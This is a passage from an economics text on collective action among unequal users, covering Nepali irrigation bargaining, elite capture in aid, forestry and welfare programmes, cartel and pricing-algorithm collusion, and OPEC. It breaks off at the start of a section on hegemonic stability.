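The governments that signed the International Whaling Commission's founding convention in 1946 wanted to conserve whales so that the industry could develop in an orderly way. By 1982, when the Commission voted to suspend commercial whaling, its members included many countries that did not hunt whales, and some of these came to oppose whaling even where stocks were healthy.

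In 1994, the International Whaling Commission accepted its scientists' method for calculating safe catches, but it has never used the method to set a commercial quota. Members could not agree even with better information about whale stocks, because some wanted a safe catch and others wanted none. Japan left in 2019, after the Commission rejected its proposal to resume limited commercial hunting. It then stopped whaling in the Antarctic and began hunting commercially in its own waters, outside the Commission's rules.

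Unlike the Texas shrimpers, who all wanted more shrimp but could not agree on how to share the cost of getting them, the countries in this dispute disagreed about the purpose of the resource. Such disagreement makes a common rule harder to reach, but it can also reduce pressure on the resource, because countries that want whales left alive do not compete to catch them. Theories of overuse tend to leave out this benefit.

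## Upstream farmers and local elites: users with power over others

A farmer at the top of a canal can take water before anyone else, and a village head may decide who gets on the aid list. Neither needs the consent of the people who lose by it. Such power often, but not always, comes with wealth, and *The Drama of the Commons* (2002) warns that a researcher who looks only at wealth may miss the effect of location. The upstream farmer's position on the canal and the local elite's control over decisions and money are the two kinds of power that have been studied most.

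### Sharing the work and sharing the water

Small irrigation systems provide food for hundreds of millions of people, according to *Coordination and Cooperation in Asymmetric Commons Dilemmas*, and are probably the most common example of a shared resource that some users can reach before others. Anderies writes that the farmers have to solve two problems, building and maintaining the canal and sharing the water it brings. The second problem makes the first harder because tail-enders have to do their share of the repairs before the season starts, without knowing how much water the head-enders will leave them.

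On many canals, though, the head-enders cannot do the repairs alone. In *Coping with Asymmetries in the Commons*, Ostrom and Gardner (1993) modelled how head-enders and tail-enders decide whether to help maintain the system, and how bargaining can make both groups better off. The following example uses invented numbers.

Suppose a dam of mud, branches and stones diverts a river into a canal, and floods destroy it every year. Rebuilding it takes 100 days of work. The head-enders can spare 60 days between them, and so can the tail-enders. A finished dam brings 240 units of water, and one built with 60 days of work brings 120. For either group, each of the first 120 units is worth one day of work. Each further unit is worth a quarter of a day, because the fields are already fairly wet, and neither group can use more than 220 units.

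| Arrangement | Days worked by head-enders and tail-enders | Water for each | Net gain of head-enders | Net gain of tail-enders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 60 and 0 | 120 and 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Equal water, equal work | 50 and 50 | 120 and 120 | 70 | 70 |
| Equal water, more work by tail-enders | 40 and 60 | 120 and 120 | 80 | 60 |

Without an agreement, the head-enders would take 220 of the 240 units from a finished dam. The tail-enders would get 20 units for at least 40 days of work, so they don't help build it. The head-enders then build what they can and take everything it brings. If the two groups agree to work 50 days each, any division that gives the tail-enders between 50 and 130 units leaves both better off than they would be without an agreement.

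The head-enders could still break the agreement once the dam is finished. In the second row, they would gain 25 by taking 220 units, but the tail-enders would not come back, and the head-enders would be 10 worse off in every later year. They are better off keeping the agreement only if they give each year at least 71 per cent of the weight of the one before. In the third row, this critical discount factor falls to 56 per cent, because the head-enders have more to lose. An agreement that favours the stronger side can therefore be easier to keep.

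Himal's *Sharing Mountain Water* describes a real bargain of this kind between two Nepali villages. In 1983, Cherlung agreed to let Artunga share its canal. They divided the water that reached Cherlung into 59 units, and Artunga got four. When the canal needed maintenance, Cherlung sent one labourer for each of its units, but Artunga had to send 16 for its four. If Cherlung supplied labour for all its 55 units, Artunga did 23 per cent of the work for 7 per cent of the water. Artunga also brought a grant from the district council, and it could buy more water from Cherlung at the going price.

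Artunga's terms were poor, but it had something that Cherlung wanted and came away with a registered right to water.

### Permanent dams in Nepal

In the early 1990s, Nepali farmers ran irrigation systems that covered about 62 per cent of the country's irrigated land. Many of these systems had dams of mud, trees and stones that needed repairs every spring before the monsoon. Governments and foreign donors wanted to spare farmers this work by building permanent headworks, the structures that divert river water into the canal.

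Ostrom's *How Farmer Managed Irrigation Systems Build Social Capital* summarises what she and her colleagues learned from 231 Nepali irrigation systems, 183 managed by farmers and 48 by government agencies. Enough water reached the tail end predictably in 53 per cent of the farmer-managed systems and 11 per cent of the agency-managed ones. The farmer-managed systems were also better maintained, lost less water between head and tail, and grew more crops a year on the same land. But nearly half of them still did not reliably get enough water to the tail.

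An official at the Ford Foundation, which funded the research, worried that readers might attribute the farmers' better results to the smaller size of their systems rather than to how they were organised. The researchers therefore added larger farmer-managed systems and smaller agency-managed ones to their sample. Lam reported in 1998 that farmers still did better after the researchers adjusted for size and slope.

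More surprisingly, systems with permanent headworks performed worse than systems without them. Ostrom explained this by the head-enders' need for labour. Where farmers have to rebuild the dam every year, they meet each spring to settle who will work and who will get water, and tail-enders can refuse to come. Farmers tended to share water more equally on canals that needed a lot of labour. A concrete dam removes the reason for the meeting, and the head-enders can water their fields thoroughly before they let any water pass.

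In the example, suppose a permanent dam brings the same 240 units and needs only 20 days of upkeep. The head-enders do all the work, take 220 units and gain 125. The tail-enders do no work and gain 20, less than in either agreement. The dam saves 80 days of work, but the two groups' combined gain rises only from 140 to 145 because so much of the water now goes to fields that hardly need it.

The tail-enders can no longer get a fair share of the water in return for labour alone. If they did all 20 days of work for half the water, the head-enders would get only 120, less than the 125 they get without an agreement. The tail-enders would have to offer money as well. In Nepal, water fees could have made tail-enders useful to the head-enders again, but Ostrom noted that not all farmers paid the fees and that the money was not spent on running the canal where it was collected.

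Lining a canal with concrete had the opposite effect to building a permanent dam. Systems with fully lined canals performed well because less water seeped away before it reached the tail. Ostrom therefore did not blame modern engineering itself. She had already argued in *Constituting Social Capital and Collective Action* (Ostrom 1994) that many donor-funded improvements disappointed because their planners ignored the farmers' own rules. A new dam or a larger irrigated area always changes who has a right to water, yet planners seldom treat this as a problem.

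The evidence for the labour explanation is suggestive but not conclusive. Permanent dams were not assigned at random, and agencies built many of the systems that had them, so it is hard to separate the effect of the dams from that of management by officials. The comparison may also leave out farmer-managed systems that broke down, since Ostrom said that some had failed totally.

### Stationary bandits

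Experimenters can remove some of this doubt by giving people different positions on an imaginary canal. Each player first decides how many tokens to invest in the canal. The total investment determines how much water there is, and the players then take water in turn, starting with the player at the head.

Janssen, Anderies and Cardenas (2011), in *Head-enders as stationary bandits in asymmetric commons*, compared games of this kind in the laboratory and in the field. The term "stationary bandits" comes from Mancur Olson's later work on government. Olson contrasted a roving bandit, who takes everything and moves on, with a stationary one, who stays and takes a regular share. The stationary bandit has reason to leave people enough to keep producing, because otherwise there will be nothing to take next year.

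Head-enders behaved the same way in both settings. They took more than an equal share but usually left enough for the others to keep investing. Downstream players revolted if the head-enders' share became very large compared with their own. Janssen and colleagues concluded that a group succeeds only if its head-enders restrain themselves.

Games with villagers in rural Colombia and Thailand show why the restraint matters. When the benefits of one round were unequal, the group invested less in the next, which reduced the water and made both contributions and benefits still more unequal. This happened partly because players took water in turn. Suppose a canal carries 100 units, the first of five players takes 40 and the other four get 15 each. If investment then falls and the canal carries only 70, the first player can still take 40, leaving the others with 7.5 each and even less reason to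 invest.

A player who cares only about tokens should invest whenever the water gained is worth more than the investment, however much the head-ender takes. Downstream players who withhold investment when the head-ender takes a very large share may therefore be giving up tokens to resist unfair treatment, much as Reuben and Riedl's high-benefit players gave up earnings by withholding contributions. They may also have calculated that the water they would get is no longer worth the investment.

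The games give head-enders no power beyond what their position gives them. On a real canal, a head-ender may also be the tail-ender's employer or creditor, and a labourer who needs wages from a landowner cannot easily refuse to dig for him. Real tail-enders may therefore accept shares of water that players in the games would reject. On some canals, small farmers, dalits (members of castes treated as untouchable) and households headed by women also have poor access to water, as tail-enders do.

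### Water for sale on the Indus

The state runs the main canals in Pakistan's Indus basin, so upstream farmers do not depend on downstream labour to divert the river. It assigns each group of farmers a legal share of the water, which is meant to leave enough for users downstream. Upstream farmers who want more than their share need officials to ignore the violation.

Jacoby and Mansuri (2017), in *Misgoverning the Commons*, tested whether political influence helps farmers near the head of a canal take more than their legal share of water. They built an index of lobbying power from the landholdings and political influence of nearly a quarter of a million irrigators. Water supply and land values fall towards the tail of most canals, partly because water seeps away, but they fell more steeply where landowners near the head had more lobbying power. In a later version, *Enforcement for sale*,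 Jacoby and Mansuri (2020) describe this pattern as consistent with officials enforcing the legal shares less strictly against influential farmers.

This evidence is indirect because the data do not record bribes or illegal outlets. Influential families may also have bought land at the head of the canals where it gave the greatest advantage. But seepage cannot easily explain a pattern linked to land-based lobbying power, because it would affect a canal in the same way whoever owned the fields beside it.

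Jacoby, Mansuri and Fatima (2021), in *Decentralizing Corruption*, came closer to measuring theft itself, using records of water flow in the canals of Punjab province. The province had handed some canals over to local farmers' organisations and left others under the irrigation bureaucracy. Theft increased on the transferred canals compared with the others, and the increase was larger where big landowners were upstream. The reform had moved decisions to the local level, where those landowners had more power.

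This result appears to contradict the Nepali one, in which farmers did better than officials. But the canals differ in whether farmers at the head need those at the tail. When a farmers' organisation takes over a large state-built canal, it does not take on a yearly task for which head-end farmers need tail-end farmers. It may gain only the authority to decide whose theft to punish.

Without effective authority, the result can be even worse. In the 1970s, farmers in the south Indian state of Karnataka had disabled six of the seven outlet gates at the lower end of one watercourse, and silt had blocked the seventh. An engineer there said the gates had been like that for three years.

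### How aid can strengthen the middleman

Punjab's reform is an example of elite capture, in which locally powerful people take a disproportionate share of the benefits or decision-making in a scheme meant for everyone. Development agencies became concerned about elite capture after they started sending more money through villages, hoping that local people would know best how to spend it.

Jean-Philippe Platteau (2004), in *Monitoring Elite Capture in Community-Driven Development*, argued that such projects can strengthen the local elites they are supposed to bypass. Agencies in a hurry to spend money want villages to form associations quickly. They come to depend on the villagers who are best at dealing with foreigners and filling in forms, and the money makes these intermediaries more powerful. In one case he describes, a foreign organisation caught the leader of a village association in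 the Sahel misusing its funds, but the villagers still supported him. They had all gained something, and thought it understandable that a leader should gain more.

Their choice makes sense if the alternative is to get nothing. Suppose a donor offers a village 100 through a leader whom nobody can replace. If he keeps 70, the villagers still gain 30, which they would lose by exposing him. Platteau suggested that donors could discipline such leaders by paying in instalments and stopping if the money did not reach the people it was for.

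Suppose the donor lets the leader keep 20 per cent and checks each instalment before paying the next. After the last instalment the donor has nothing left to withhold, so the leader keeps 70 per cent of that instalment.

| Payment | Weight the leader must give to next year, compared with this year | Villagers receive if he is honest at first |
|---|---|---|
| 100 at once | No weight is enough | 30 |
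| 50, then 50 | At least 71% | 55 |
| 20, then 80 | At least 18% | 40 |

A larger final payment gives the leader a stronger reason to behave well at first, but also leaves him more money to take at the end. Both schemes fail if he can find another donor. A leader who takes 35 from the first instalment and then moves to a new donor loses nothing by being caught, so donors would have to tell one another about him. Competition between donors for suitable villages weakens their control over leaders, just as an outside option weakens a fisher's interest in conserving a bay.

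### Capture in forests and welfare programmes

Since the 1980s, governments have transferred many forests to local users. Some villagers may keep most of the benefits if nobody obliges them to share. Persha and Andersson (2014) observed in *Elite Capture Risk and Mitigation in Decentralized Forest Governance Regimes* that there was little evidence on when decentralisation leads to such capture or whether well-designed institutions can prevent it.

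Elite capture does not always appear in a user group's accounts. Iversen and colleagues (2006), in *High Value Forests, Hidden Economies and Elite Capture*, studied user groups in Nepal's Terai, the lowlands along the Indian border, where forests contain valuable timber. The groups passed on some of the benefit by selling timber to members for less than it was worth, a hidden subsidy that mostly helped the better-off.

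For example, suppose a group sells its members timber worth 100 rupees a unit for 20 rupees. A household building a large house buys 50 units and receives a subsidy worth 4,000 rupees. A poor household that needs two units to mend a roof receives 160 rupees. The group records only its income of 1,040 rupees, which it might spend on a path for everybody. The rule treats all members alike and no one has stolen anything, but the richer household has received 25 times as much subsidy.

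Capture is usually easier to measure in a welfare programme, because researchers can compare the people who receive aid with those who ought to. In *Does Elite Capture Matter?*, Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) did this in Indonesia, using data on existing programmes and an experiment that varied how much influence elites had over who received aid. Among households with the same level of consumption, village elites and their relatives were on the whole no more likely than others to benefit.

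Within this average, people with formal positions and their relatives were more likely to receive aid, while informal leaders were less likely to. But Alatas and colleagues calculated that eliminating capture entirely would raise the programmes' contribution to welfare by less than 1 per cent. The gain would be small because formal leaders and their relatives made up at most 15 per cent of the population, were at most about 8 percentage points more likely to receive benefits, and were only 9 per cent richer than other people.

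The loss is so small for two reasons. First, capture diverts few benefits. An extra 8 per cent of 15 per cent of households is 1.2 per cent of all households, so if a programme covers 30 per cent of households, capture diverts about one benefit in 25. Second, each diverted benefit goes to somebody who is only 9 per cent richer and therefore values the money only about 9 per cent less. Multiplying one in 25 by 9 per cent gives a loss of less than half of 1 per cent.

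Such a calculation counts only benefits that reached the wrong household. In 2006 the economist Benjamin Olken estimated that at least 18 per cent of the subsidised rice distributed by an Indonesian programme disappeared before it reached anyone on the lists. The calculation's result also depends on elites being scarcely richer than their neighbours and on each household receiving one modest benefit. In the Terai, a valuable forest offers much more to take, and the bigger the house a household can afford to build, the more it can benefit from the timber.

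Dasgupta and Beard (2007), in *Community Driven Development, Collective Action and Elite Capture in Indonesia*, distinguished elite control, in which powerful people run a project, from elite capture, in which they take its benefits. In an Indonesian programme against urban poverty, they found communities where elites controlled the project but still delivered its benefits to the poor. Where power was most evenly distributed, less of the money went to the poor. Where elites and others both took part in running the project, communities could correct capture when it occurred.

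Dasgupta and Beard based their distinction between control and capture on a few communities, too few to show how often control turns into capture. But it gives researchers a reason not to infer capture from a list of committee members. An educated landowner may lead because nobody else has the time, so researchers have to measure separately whether he also takes most of the benefit.

### What the strong need from the weak

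Labour on a Nepali canal and tokens in an irrigation game are both contributions that the powerful member wants and the weaker one can withhold. The powerful show more restraint when they need such a contribution regularly, and less when concrete, officials or an outside donor replaces it.

This dependence is often a matter of degree, because even a group that could do all the work might find it exhausting. Suppose each successive day of work is more tiring, so that a group's total effort is the square of its days divided by 100. One group working 100 days alone would spend 100 units of effort, while two groups working 50 days each would spend 25 each. The stronger group could manage alone, but the weaker one's help would save it 75 units, so it would be willing to give up some water in return. With a permanent dam that needs 20 days of work, the same help would save it only 3 units.

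Upstream users may also have to do the work of protecting springs and preventing erosion, since mostly people in the hills are able to do it. Users below them may pay part of the cost. Upstream users still take water first, but they now want payments that downstream users can withhold. A town that depends on a river can offer hill farmers more than a few tail-end households can.

Even when the strong depend on weaker users, they may not treat them fairly. Artunga got its water on much worse terms than Cherlung, and a stationary bandit leaves people just enough to keep them working. This dependence gives weaker users little protection if they depend even more on the strong. A sharecropper who stays away from canal repairs might lose his field, so the landowner can ignore his threat to do so. It also does little for people whose labour the strong can easily replace, such as one household among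 hundreds. The others would have to stay away as well, so the weak face a collective-action problem of their own, which grows with their number if they have to organise in secret.

### Audits, participation and organisation

Governments and aid agencies have tried to restrain local elites either by inspecting them or by giving other villagers more say. Olken compared the two in *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), an experiment with more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. He had engineers estimate what each road should have cost and compared this with what the village said it had spent. Raising the chance of a government audit from 4 to 100 per cent reduced the share of spending that went missing by about 8 percentage points. But in villages facing an audit, project officials were more likely to give jobs to their relatives, which auditors could not easily object to.

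Encouraging more villagers to monitor the project made little difference on average, and reduced the missing money only where free riding and elite capture were already limited. Villagers have a reason to free ride because anyone who complains about a missing truckload of stone bears the risk alone, while everybody gets the better road.

In *Reshaping Institutions*, Casey, Glennerster and Miguel (2012) tested a broader form of participation in Sierra Leone. A programme gave randomly chosen villages grants for local projects and required that women and young people be included in the decisions. The villages got better public goods and were somewhat better off economically, but the programme had no lasting effect on collective action, how villages made decisions or the involvement of marginalised groups. People with little influence gained seats at the project's meetings, but the programme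 did not make village leaders any more dependent on them afterwards.

Poorer users seem to do better when they organise themselves. Lund and Saito-Jensen (2013), in *Revisiting the Issue of Elite Capture of Participatory Initiatives*, returned to community forestry schemes in Tanzania and India that earlier research had described as captured by elites. In both cases, groups that the elites had dominated had since challenged them and obtained a better deal. Researchers who study a scheme only in its first years may therefore mistake temporary elite control for a permanent outcome. Two cases are too few to establish how common this is, and elites may remain in control of schemes that researchers have not thought worth revisiting.

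*Elite Capture and Forest Governance in India*, a 2014 dissertation, supports the same idea with in-depth comparisons of three local governments and seven years of timber data from 38. It concludes that capture falls when the state or another outside body directs benefits specifically to the poor, and when individuals or groups independent of the elite constantly challenge its authority. The two can reinforce each other, since people with a definite entitlement know what to demand. But the poor may also organise more easily where the elite was already weaker, so these challenges may be partly a result of limited capture rather than its cause.

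Groundwater makes both bargaining and supervision more difficult. Farmers along a canal can see when somebody upstream has opened a gate, and tail-enders on a Nepali canal find out each season whether the head-enders have kept their side of the bargain. Farmers who share an aquifer, however, often do not know how large it is or how fast it is shrinking. Zaman, Jeuland and colleagues (2026), who studied self-governance among farmers sharing pumped irrigation, point out that this makes it hard for farmers to coordinate how much they pump or to take the long-term consequences into account. Agreements may also be fragile or short-lived, because they rely on continual bargaining and voluntary compliance.

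## Cartels: how the number and inequality of firms affect collusion

Like farmers who share an aquifer, firms that agree to keep prices high depend on voluntary compliance. No court will enforce their agreement, and in most countries competition authorities fine them for making it. A high price harms buyers, but it is a public good for sellers, because even a seller that did nothing to maintain it benefits. Economists call it collusion when firms jointly keep prices high. Collusion is explicit in a cartel, whose members agree on prices or output, and tacit when firms keep prices high without any agreement, because each expects the others to retaliate against a price cut.

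### Cutting output alone

Olson applied his condition for paying alone to a firm considering a cut in output. Whether the firm gains depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which total sales fall when the price rises by 1 per cent. If the elasticity is a quarter, a 1 per cent cut in the industry's output raises the price by 4 per cent. A firm that supplies a quarter of the market must cut its own output by 4 per cent to achieve this, so it breaks even, while a larger firm gains and a smaller one loses. A firm therefore restricts output alone only if its share of sales is at least the elasticity of demand. In an industry of 1,000 equal firms, the elasticity would have to be a thousandth or less for any firm to do so.

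Suppose the elasticity is 0.4. If three firms are equal, none cuts output, because each has a share of only 0.33. If the shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the largest firm cuts output and the other two get the higher price without cutting theirs. Inequality helps here, as it did with the flood bank. But Olson assumes that production costs nothing and that rivals do not respond, whereas firms with spare capacity would normally sell more at the higher price.

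### The temptation to undercut

Firms that compete year after year can also threaten one another with price wars. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, describes the standard model. All firms sell the same product at the same cost, and customers buy from the cheapest. Suppose three equal firms share a collusive profit of 90 a year, so that each earns 30. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole 90 but starts a price war that permanently ends all profits.

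Let δ be the weight that firms give to next year's profit compared with this year's, and s a firm's share of the collusive profit. Colluding forever is worth s / (1 − δ) times the yearly total, and cheating is worth the total once. The firm therefore keeps to the high price if

δ ≥ 1 − s

With n equal firms, each firm's share s is 1/n, so the critical discount factor is (n − 1)/n. When shares are unequal, the smallest firm has the strongest temptation to cheat, so its share determines the critical discount factor for the whole group.

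| Firms | Least weight the largest firm must give to next year | Least weight the smallest firm must give |
|---|---|---|
| Two equal | 50% | 50% |
| Three equal | 67% | 67% |
| Three with 60, 30 and 10 per cent | 40% | 90% |
| Ten equal | 90% | 90% |

The three unequal firms must be as patient as ten equal firms to sustain collusion, although their effective number is only 2.2. This contradicts Olson's prediction that unequal groups do better. The largest firm has a strong incentive to collude, but it cannot make up for the smallest firm's price cut, because all the customers go to the cheapest seller.

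The largest firm could solve the problem by letting the other two take some of its sales until all three firms had a third of the market. Ivaldi and colleagues point out that market shares are not fixed in this model. But a firm's share usually reflects differences, such as in costs or product quality, that are harder to remove.

Unequal patience hinders collusion less, because firms can adjust their market shares to it. Suppose three firms value next year's profit at 90, 70 and 50 per cent of this year's. To stay in the cartel, they need shares of at least 10, 30 and 50 per cent respectively. These add up to 90 per cent, so the firms can collude if the most patient one accepts a small share. *Collusion and heterogeneity of firms* proves the general rule that collusion is possible if the average discount factor of the n firms is above (n − 1)/n.

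In the model, these conditions are easy to meet. If firms discount the future at an interest rate of 5 per cent and discover a price cut within a year, as many as 21 equal firms could collude. But the model leaves out how firms settle on one of many possible prices, and how long a secret discount to a large customer may go unnoticed. It also assumes that the market will last. If there is a 20 per cent chance each year that an outside innovator will drive both members of a duopoly out of business, their critical discount factor rises from 50 to 62.5 per cent.

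Olson's effect can return if somebody has to pay to set up the collusion. Suppose the three firms need a system for checking one another's sales, which costs 200 once, and a single firm must pay the whole cost. If each firm values next year's profits at 80 per cent of this year's, a third of the yearly profit of 90 is worth 150 over time, so no firm will pay if all three are equal. With shares of 50, 25 and 25 per cent, the largest firm's profits are worth 225, and it pays. With shares of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, the largest firm would also pay, but the smallest would then cheat. In this example, collusion succeeds only when inequality is moderate.

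### Unequal capacities and costs

A firm cannot take more customers than it can serve, so a small firm with little capacity is less of a threat to a cartel than the table suggests. Compte, Jenny and Rey (2003), in *Capacity constraints, Mergers and Collusion*, worked out how the distribution of capacity affects collusion. In the following examples, customers want 100 units a year, production costs nothing, and the firms divide sales in the way that makes collusion easiest.

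| Capacities of the three firms | Critical discount factor |
|---|---|
| 50, 50 and 50 | 33% |
| 90, 30 and 30 | 60% |
| 100, 100 and 100 | 67% |
| 200, 50 and 50 | 50% |

When total capacity is 150, inequality makes collusion harder because the smaller firms cannot properly punish the largest one for cheating. The firm with a capacity of 90 sells 60 units while the cartel lasts and 90 if it cheats. Its rivals can supply only 60 units, so even in a price war it can sell the remaining 40 units buyers want at the full price. By cheating, it gains 30 once and loses 20 in every later year.

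When the total capacity is 300, inequality makes collusion easier. The two small firms can still supply the whole market together, so they can threaten the large one with the loss of all its profits. Neither can take more than half the market by cheating, whereas each of three equal firms could take all of it.

Large firms may also be reluctant to punish others. A price war against a small rival lowers the price of everything the large firm sells, so it may cost the large firm more than the small one.

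Compte and colleagues applied their model to the French market for bottled water, where Nestlé bid for Perrier in 1992. They estimated that Perrier could have supplied the whole market alone, while Nestlé and BSN, the other large producer, could each have supplied about 34 per cent of it. The model gives a critical discount factor of 59 per cent for these three firms. If Nestlé had simply absorbed Perrier, it would have been 74 per cent for the two remaining firms. Reducing the number of firms would therefore have made collusion harder, though it would also have left one firm dominant.

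Nestlé and Perrier planned to transfer Volvic, one of Perrier's main springs, to BSN, which would have left two firms of similar size. If each could then have supplied the whole market, the critical discount factor would have fallen to 50 per cent. The European Commission objected to the merger with or without the transfer. It approved the merger after Nestlé promised to sell several brands and 3 billion litres of capacity to a third company.

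*Tacit Collusion, Cost Asymmetries, and Mergers* (Vasconcelos, 2005) models firms whose costs depend on how much of a particular asset they own. In this model, a merger hinders collusion if it makes ownership more unequal. According to Garrod and Olczak, the model implies that collusion is harder when the largest firm is larger or the smallest is smaller.

Cost differences alone can have a similar effect. Suppose two firms sell a product for which customers will pay 10, and it costs one firm 2 to make and the other 4. In a price war, the low-cost firm can still sell to everybody at just under 4, so it has less to fear from one. The critical discount factor is 67 per cent if the firms share sales equally and 57 per cent if the low-cost firm gets 57 per cent of sales. Both are above the 50 per cent that two firms with equal costs need.

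### Staying outside the cartel

A firm can also stay out of the cartel and still benefit from the high price. The economist Reinhard Selten studied this choice in a 1973 article with the phrase "4 are few and 6 are many" in its title. In his model, firms first decide whether to join a cartel with binding output limits, and outsiders then produce as much as they like.

Suppose all the firms together could earn at most 100 and the price falls steadily as output rises. If all but one form a cartel and choose their most profitable output, the outsider earns 25. Each member of a complete cartel of n firms earns 100/n, so no firm gains by staying out if there are four or fewer. With five firms, each member would earn 20, so every firm would prefer to stay out while the others formed the cartel.

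In Bos and Harrington's *Endogenous cartel formation with heterogeneous firms*, firms of different sizes choose whether to join a cartel. If firms are patient enough, there is a stable cartel of the largest firms. Very small firms stay out, price just below the cartel and sell all they can produce. This is another case of what Olson called the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

### Market experiments

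In the laboratory, collusion without communication disappears quickly as the number of sellers rises. *Two are few and four are many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2004) reports experiments with markets of two to five firms, in which each player chose how much to produce. Pairs sometimes colluded, and groups of three produced roughly what theory predicts for selfish firms that meet only once. Groups of four and five never colluded. This pattern seems to largely hold when players have more time. In a later experiment with 1,200 four-second periods, pairs eventually became fairly collusive, but no group of four did so permanently.

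Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr (2018), in *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies*, combined earlier experiments with two of their own, which had 368 participants. Tacit collusion was lower with three firms than with two, and lower still with four. They found the decrease from three firms to four, which earlier researchers had been unable to confirm, among both equal and unequal firms.

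Horstmann's dissertation gives an idea of the size of the effect. In one experiment, 240 students ran equal firms in markets of two or three firms for about half an hour. The table shows average profits on a scale from 0, the level predicted for selfish firms in a single round, to 1, the highest level the firms could reach together.

| What firms chose | Two firms | Three firms |
|---|---|---|
| Prices, in separate rounds | 0.86 | 0.68 |
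| Prices, changeable at any moment | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Quantities, in separate rounds | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| Quantities, changeable at any moment | 0.76 | 0.23 |

Pairs did better in all four comparisons, but there were only about 12 markets of each kind and their profits varied widely, so the individual figures are imprecise. Players could see each rival's price, quantity and profit, which makes cheating much easier to detect than in most real markets.

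Players in laboratory markets collude more when they can talk. Fonseca and Normann found in *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion* (2012) that communication raised profits whatever the number of firms, and most in medium-sized groups. A likely reason is that pairs often collude without talking, while large groups have trouble keeping an agreement even after they have talked. If firms respond to the same incentives outside the laboratory, illegal agreements should be most common in industries with too many firms for tacit collusion but few enough for an agreement to hold.

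### Why numbers matter more here than in public-goods games

Large groups did well in the public-goods experiments mainly when the marginal per capita return (MPCR) was fixed, so that each newcomer could add to everybody's income. But a cartel's profit is limited, and each new member takes a share of it.

The critical discount factor in a price cartel is 0.9 for ten firms and 0.99 for a hundred, but in the linear public-goods game it never exceeded 0.625 when the group's return was fixed. Sharing a limited return is therefore not the whole explanation. The factor is higher in a cartel because a firm that cuts its price takes the customers of all the others, while a free rider in the public-goods game saves at most their own contribution.

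A single cheat also does more damage in a market than in a public goods game. If 39 of 40 players contribute all 20 of their tokens at an MPCR of 0.4, each contributor still ends up with 312 tokens, compared with 20 if nobody had contributed. If one of 40 firms selling the same product undercuts the rest, the other 39 sell nothing.

*Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* tests whether the number of firms affects collusion apart from its effect on the temptation to cheat. The experimenters adjusted the payoffs to keep that temptation the same as the number of firms grew, and found that the number had no direct effect on average output or profit. In real markets, the temptation usually rises with the number of firms, so the result explains why large groups fail to collude but doesn't show how they could succeed.

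### Pricing algorithms

Firms increasingly use software to set their prices, and such software may learn to collude without being told to. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues had simple learning programs compete on price in a simulated market. Pairs of programs achieved about 85 per cent of the possible gain from collusion, groups of three 64 per cent and groups of four 56 per cent. Unequal costs or demand lowered the gains only moderately.

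More sellers therefore meant less collusion, as with human players, but groups of four programs still colluded where groups of four people mostly had not. The programs trained for a very long time against the same opponents in a stable market. They would have much less opportunity to learn if firms changed their software or faced new competitors.

### Merger cases and prosecuted cartels

Tacit collusion is hard to observe outside the laboratory and is generally legal, so there are few court cases to study. *Tacit collusion, firm asymmetries and numbers* (Davies, Olczak and Coles, 2011) instead examines merger decisions to see when the European Commission expected the remaining firms to collude tacitly. The Commission rarely expected this, and when it did, it was mostly in markets with two firms of roughly equal size.

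Prosecuted cartels, by contrast, had six members on average, and often more, and their members' market shares were often very unequal, according to *Tacit versus Overt Collusion* (Davies and Olczak, 2008). Davies and Olczak doubt that one model can explain both tacit and overt collusion. Cartel members can meet, divide up customers, check one another's sales and compensate a firm that loses by the agreement, all of which is difficult without communication.

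Both bodies of evidence are biased samples. The merger decisions record what officials expected, and officials who had learned the standard theory would expect collusion between two equal firms. The cartel cases include only cartels that the authorities caught, and a cartel with many members has more people who might confess. Many small cartels may remain undiscovered, and some industries with two or three firms may not need a cartel.

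The evidence on how long cartels last is also mixed. In one statistical analysis, cartels in more concentrated industries lasted longer. But in a study of 81 international cartels, Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow (2011) found no significant effect of the number of participants. Cartels that had a plan for compensating members when demand changed were less likely to break up of their own accord, whereas those that punished suspected cheats were more likely to. Punishment may not have caused the breakups, since cartels in trouble have more cheats to punish. The findings suggest that large or unequal groups can survive if they have a way to adjust their agreement.

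### OPEC and Saudi Arabia

The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) is the best-known cartel that operates openly, which it can do because its members are sovereign states. Its largest producer, Saudi Arabia, has often cut output while smaller members exceeded their quotas, much as Olson would expect.

Cutting output to raise the price pays only while demand is inelastic. Suppose a 1 per cent fall in world supply raises the price of oil by 15 per cent at first, but by only 3 per cent once drivers have bought smaller cars and other countries have drilled new wells. A country that sells a tenth of the world's oil must cut its own sales by 10 per cent to remove 1 per cent of the supply, so it gains at first but loses once the price rise has shrunk to 3 per cent.

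In the early 1980s, demand for oil fell and producers outside OPEC expanded. Saudi Arabia, a large OPEC member, carried much of the burden of defending the price, cutting its output from about 10 million barrels a day in 1981 to less than 3 million in the summer of 1985. It then stopped defending the price and began to win back customers, and the price fell by more than half within a year.

Saudi Arabia can punish other producers because it keeps spare wells that it can quickly bring into use. But a price war costs it money on every barrel it sells, as Compte and colleagues' model would suggest, so it has often tolerated some cheating. In July 2023, it began an extra voluntary cut of a million barrels a day, while Iraq and Kazakhstan repeatedly exceeded their quotas. In April 2025, Saudi Arabia and seven other members of OPEC+, a wider group that includes Russia, decided to raise output in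 May by three times the planned amount. Many analysts saw this partly as a warning to the overproducing countries.

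## Great powers: cooperation led by one state or a few

In the early 1980s, Saudi Arabia held up the price of oil for every exporter, largely at its own expense. Some economists and political scientists have argued that the world economy needs a country in that position. They call it a hegemon, meaning a state far more powerful than any other. Keohane (1982), in *The demand for international regimes*, describes their "theory of hegemonic stability" as the view that strong international rules develop more easily when one state holds most of the power.

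### Kindleberger on the 1930s

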